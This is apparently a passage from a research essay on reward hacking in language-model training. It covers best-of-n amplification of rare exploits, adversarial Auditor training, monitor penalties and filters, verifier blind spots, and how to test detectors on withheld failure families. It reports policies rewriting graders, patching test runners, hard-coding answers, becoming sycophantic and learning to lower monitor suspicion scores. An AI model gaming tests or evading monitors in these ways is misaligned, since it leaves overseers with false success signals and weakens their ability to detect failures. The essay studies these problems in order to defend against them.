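### A rare blind spot after repeated selection

Keeping the best of many outputs is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains a rewritten grader, and that the reward model scores these outputs above all others. The developer samples n outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it contains a rewritten grader is

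1 − (1 − 0.001)^n,

which is 1.6% for n = 16. If the developer trains the policy to reproduce the selected outputs exactly and then repeats the process, the share reaches 23% after the second round and 98% after the third.

A detector with 90% recall on rewritten graders may not solve this. If the developer discards every output it flags before selecting the best, the outcome depends on which 10% the detector misses.

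| Round | No detector | Misses a random 10% | Always misses the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 98% | 0.4% | 34% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.7% | 99.9% |

Suppose the policy generates 16 samples per prompt and each rewritten grader has an independent 10% chance of evading the detector. The share of outputs with a rewritten grader then grows by a factor of about 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 per round. With eight samples per prompt, the factor would be about 0.8, so the share would shrink. But if the detector always misses one kind of rewrite, such as a patched test runner, the policy ends up producing only that kind, and the detector's recall on the policy's outputs falls from 90% to almost zero.

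Recall on a withheld family is 90% in both cases, so the developer has to examine the misses to tell them apart. For example, Kisielewicz and colleagues' web-attack detector missed plain-text traversal attacks far more often than those in one unusual encoding. Optimisation could amplify this kind of pattern.

### Training an adversary and a detector together

One way to find blind spots early is to train a model to look for them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, the researchers kept a reward model fixed and trained two other models around it. The Hacker is a language model that learns to earn high rewards without being recognised as exploitative. The Auditor is a classifier that reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The researchers kept updating the Auditor on the Hacker's new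 outputs, along with a store of older ones. They then froze the Auditor and trained an ordinary policy on

gated reward = r(x, y) × A(x, y)^γ,

where γ sets how severely the Auditor's doubts reduce the reward. With γ = 2, a response keeps 81% of its reward if A is 0.9, and 4% if A is 0.2.

The reward model's scores alone could not have separated the genuine responses from the exploitative ones. Among 500 of each that it scored above 0.85, the genuine responses averaged 0.91 and the exploitative ones 0.89. The Auditor's averages for the same two groups were 0.89 and 0.21.

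Without an Auditor, the reward kept rising after real performance stopped rising with it, but the timing varied. The gap appeared late for sycophancy. For length bias, real performance peaked early and then declined. For code gaming, in which the model hard-codes answers or manipulates tests, performance dropped abruptly below that of the untrained policy. A developer who checks the reward model against the policy's outputs only once, early in training, could easily miss the gap.

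The researchers also trained an Auditor on one kind of exploit and tested it on the others. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77, close to the 0.79 to 0.84 it reached on the kind it was trained on. Transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62. The next table shows how policies behaved after training with each Auditor.

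| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Mean length (tokens) | Code gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

How well an Auditor detected a failure it was not trained on only roughly predicted how much it reduced that failure. The sycophancy Auditor reduced length bias about 90% as much as the Auditor trained on length bias did, and the same was true in reverse. The sycophancy and length bias Auditors achieved 31% and 23% of the possible reduction in code gaming. But the code gaming Auditor achieved 52% and 55% of the possible reduction in sycophancy and length bias, although it was little better than chance at detecting them.

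Part of the benefit may come from keeping the policy closer to the original rather than from detection. The gate lowers every reward to some extent, which makes the penalty for moving away from the original policy relatively stronger, and the original policy was much less sycophantic (36.2%). The paper's ablation fits this explanation. An Auditor trained on randomly chosen negative examples had an average AUROC of 0.58, yet it cut sycophancy in one model from 67.6% to 49.2% and code gaming from 56.9% to 39.6%, roughly half of the full method's effect. Training a policy with shuffled Auditor scores would show how much of the reduction occurs without detection. The three kinds of exploit also came from different datasets and tasks, so the exploit mechanism changed together with the dataset and task.

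Exploits also spread from one family to another. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to exploit known reward-model biases but left five biases out of the preference training. The model came to exploit those five more often too, although it had previously been trained on documents describing them. A policy that learns exploits in one family can therefore use more exploits in another family where the detector works poorly.

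### Detectors as penalties and filters

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested whether a detector's accuracy before training predicts how well it works during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on coding problems where an answer could overwrite the function that tests it. They ran each condition with ten different random seeds. They counted a run as reward hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its original level.

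One detector was a probe trained on other datasets. The other was a large language model whose instructions described reward hacking in general but did not mention this loophole. The researchers used examples from the coding environment to set the language model's threshold, so the environment was not fully held out. When they penalized every flagged answer, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

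For comparison, they simulated detectors that give the correct label except for random errors. Simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. As in the example above, random errors gave the policy no pattern to learn.

The rewards help to explain how accurate such a detector must be. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. The paper's figures imply a penalty of 3 points for a flagged answer. If a detector is right with probability a, and the policy solves a share s of the problems honestly, the average rewards are

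- 3.5 − 3a for hacking
- 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a) for an honest attempt

If the detector's accuracy a is 0.9 and the policy can solve a share s = 0.35 of the problems, hacking earns a reward of 0.8 and honesty earns 1.25. The two rewards are equal when a = 1 − s/2, which is 82.5% accuracy in this case. If the policy could solve half the problems, 75% would be enough. The accuracy needed therefore depends on the policy's skill, which tests of the detector don't measure. Even without a detector, easier problems reduced the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%.

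Four language models had similar accuracy as judges before training but performed differently during it. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. In three runs that trained against the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43% as the policy changed. The accuracy of the other three judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs, although they were not used in that training. A second judge is therefore not necessarily an independent check, though Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate.

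They also trained the model to write short biographies, with a reward that favoured detail and so encouraged invented facts. The probe's recall was 68% on its own training data but only about 30% on the facts the model invented as a result of this training. This is the most direct evidence here that a detector can lose recall on failures that training produces.

How the developer uses the detector also matters. A penalty rewards any change that lowers the suspicion score, whether or not the behaviour improves, while a filter only removes flagged answers from the training data. Filtering with the probe stopped the policy from learning to lower the probe's scores, but hacks the probe had missed from the start could still spread. Filtering with the language-model judges brought no benefit. Larger penalties reduced hacking but increased adaptation to the probe. The largest penalty grew with the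 suspicion score, and 40% of the runs that used it collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

Changes to the setup improved the results in some cases. With a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier problems, invented facts in the biographies fell by 86 percentage points compared with training without a detector. With the improved probe, they fell by only 9 points. In the coding task, a probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones, but training such a probe requires the developer to already have examples of the failure. All these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers knew about and could check for.

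### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Several studies have compared reward models' scores on accuracy benchmarks with the results of using the models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark covering six skill areas. In most of these areas, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The team also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other evaluations. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

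The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 of the reward models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped because they had been built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results with PPO.

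This difference would be expected if selection pressure matters, because choosing among 16 ordinary responses rarely exposes a blind spot that occurs once in 1,000. But the researchers favour a different explanation, the mismatch between reward model and policy, and their experiment doesn't measure blind spots.

*R-Align* (2026) gives a clearer example of reward hacking. It used two language models with similar benchmark accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to supervise training of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on other tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

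*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward partly by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models judge responses by an individual user's preferences, reports even lower correlations. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking when used to choose the best of several responses, and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The published values match what a comparison of six reward models would give, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily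 be due to chance.

None of these comparisons used scores on withheld families of failure. Such scores might better predict how the trained policy behaves, because they come closer to testing for blind spots, but checking this would require training policies on many reward models.

### What a verifier's own record cannot reveal

For coding and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines what the training record can show about a verifier's mistakes. Let R(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts answer y to prompt x and 0 otherwise, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A hack is an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts (R = 1 and c = 0).

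If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 80% during training while q rises from 20% to 60%. Reward rises by 30 points, but correctness falls from 40% to 32%. In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout training when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, improved and then declined when they began at 30%, and declined throughout when they began at 50%. So a blind spot in the verifier doesn't always make correctness decline within a given amount of training.

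The developer can observe p but not q. Moya and colleagues compare two situations with the same verifier, starting policy and training algorithm. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. The verifier gives the same rewards either way, so the answers, updates and logs have the same probability distribution. A monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm equally often in both situations, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

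The same idea implies that for any monitor and any accepted answer, there is some possible pattern of correctness under which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time, even if the developer knows that hacks exist. It also implies that no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. An adjustment that makes one group of accepted answers rarer helps if those answers are hacks and does harm if they are correct.

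The results assume that the verifier stays fixed, that it never rejects a correct answer, and that there is no other information about correctness. The last assumption matters most. The record includes the full text of every answer, but in the mathematics, any accepted answer could be right or wrong. A person who reads a rewritten grader can tell that it is a hack because they know the task. A detector trained on hard-coded answers may have similar knowledge from outside the verifier, if what it learned applies to rewritten graders. The proposition therefore shows that a detector's value depends on outside knowledge, not that detectors are useless. A leave-family-out test is one way to check whether that knowledge transfers.

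More direct outside evidence comes from audits, which establish whether accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues used audits to adjust training so that known hacks become less likely, but removed the part of the adjustment that would slow the growth in acceptance. They tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the right two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

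Auditing a quarter was enough here because there was one planted hack and it was common from the start. Rare hacks are much harder to find this way. If one accepted answer in 10,000 contains a rewritten grader, a developer would need about 30,000 random audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### The case for testing on withheld requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, make a general argument for withholding whole requirements from training. They start from the problem that no single measure captures everything people want from an AI system. Better imitation of human drivers on ordinary roads, for instance, can raise a driving model's average score while it gets worse at handling rare hazards. They propose writing many narrow requirements, which they call proxies. Each has a loss function ℓ, a distribution of examples D and a threshold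 τ, the highest average loss that is acceptable. A system h should minimise

P(average loss of h on D > τ),

where the probability is over requirements drawn at random from some distribution T. Once a system meets one requirement, doing even better on it cannot make up for failing another.

The same framework can describe a failure detector. Each family of failures is a requirement, the loss is the share of failures the detector misses, and the threshold might be 20%. Excellent recall on hard-coded answers then cannot make up for poor recall on rewritten graders. Testing the detector on requirements left out of its training is a leave-family-out test.

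Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much evidence such a test provides. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a system that exceeds the threshold by more than γ on more than a share ε of all requirements, and accepts a probability δ of passing such a system by mistake. It is enough to draw

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, with k = ln 2 / (2γ²) examples of each,

rounding both up, and to accept the system only if it passes every one. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this means 60 requirements with 35 examples each. Four families are far too few, because a system that fails half of all requirements would still have a 6% chance of passing four.

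Measuring the gap between training requirements and new ones is harder. When the gap is measured by squared violations of the threshold, a simple method needs 3,506 new requirements to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A more efficient method needs fewer examples, but the number of requirements must provably still grow in proportion to 1/ε² in the worst case, where ε is the margin of error. For comparison, RewardHackBench has only 13 patterns.

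The guarantee holds only if the developer did not use the test to choose the system. The theory also does not establish how many requirements a system must train on before it does well on others.

### Adaptive behaviour and future failures

All of these guarantees depend on T. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that a set of many near-duplicate requirements can still omit important ones, and that an AI system used to write requirements might share blind spots with the system being tested. Their results also apply only to a fixed distribution, which is a serious restriction if the detector's scores influence later behaviour.

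Suppose a detector has passed a test on 60 families and handles badly only families that make up 10% of failures under T. If training multiplies that share by w, it becomes w × 10%. At w = 10, every failure could be one the detector handles badly, so the guarantee provides no assurance. In the example at the start of this section, three rounds of selection increased the share of rewritten graders almost a thousandfold. Even the score on the worst tested family doesn't account for an untested family that is worse.

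A similar change can occur even if nobody trains on the detector's scores. Suppose a deployed system produces 100 failures a week, and the detector flags 90 of them. The developers fix whatever causes those 90, and the next version produces only the other ten. The detector's recall has fallen from 90% to zero, although the detector itself has not changed. The new version is still better because it fails less often, but the earlier recall figure no longer applies.

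Some kinds of failure become possible only after the test. An agent that can only return text cannot rewrite its grader, so a collection of its failures might include hard-coded answers and flattery but no grader tampering. Tampering may become possible if the developer later gives the agent access to files. New users, tasks and underlying models can also lead to new kinds of failure, and developers cannot predict how different the next kind will be from the number they have already seen.

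Developers can update the test by auditing a random sample of current outputs, including those the detector did not flag. Auditing only flagged outputs would reveal false alarms but no misses. When an audit finds a new kind of failure, the developer has to decide whether to train on it or reserve it for testing. Training on it should improve the detector, but the developer can then no longer use it to test how the detector handles kinds of failure it was not trained on.
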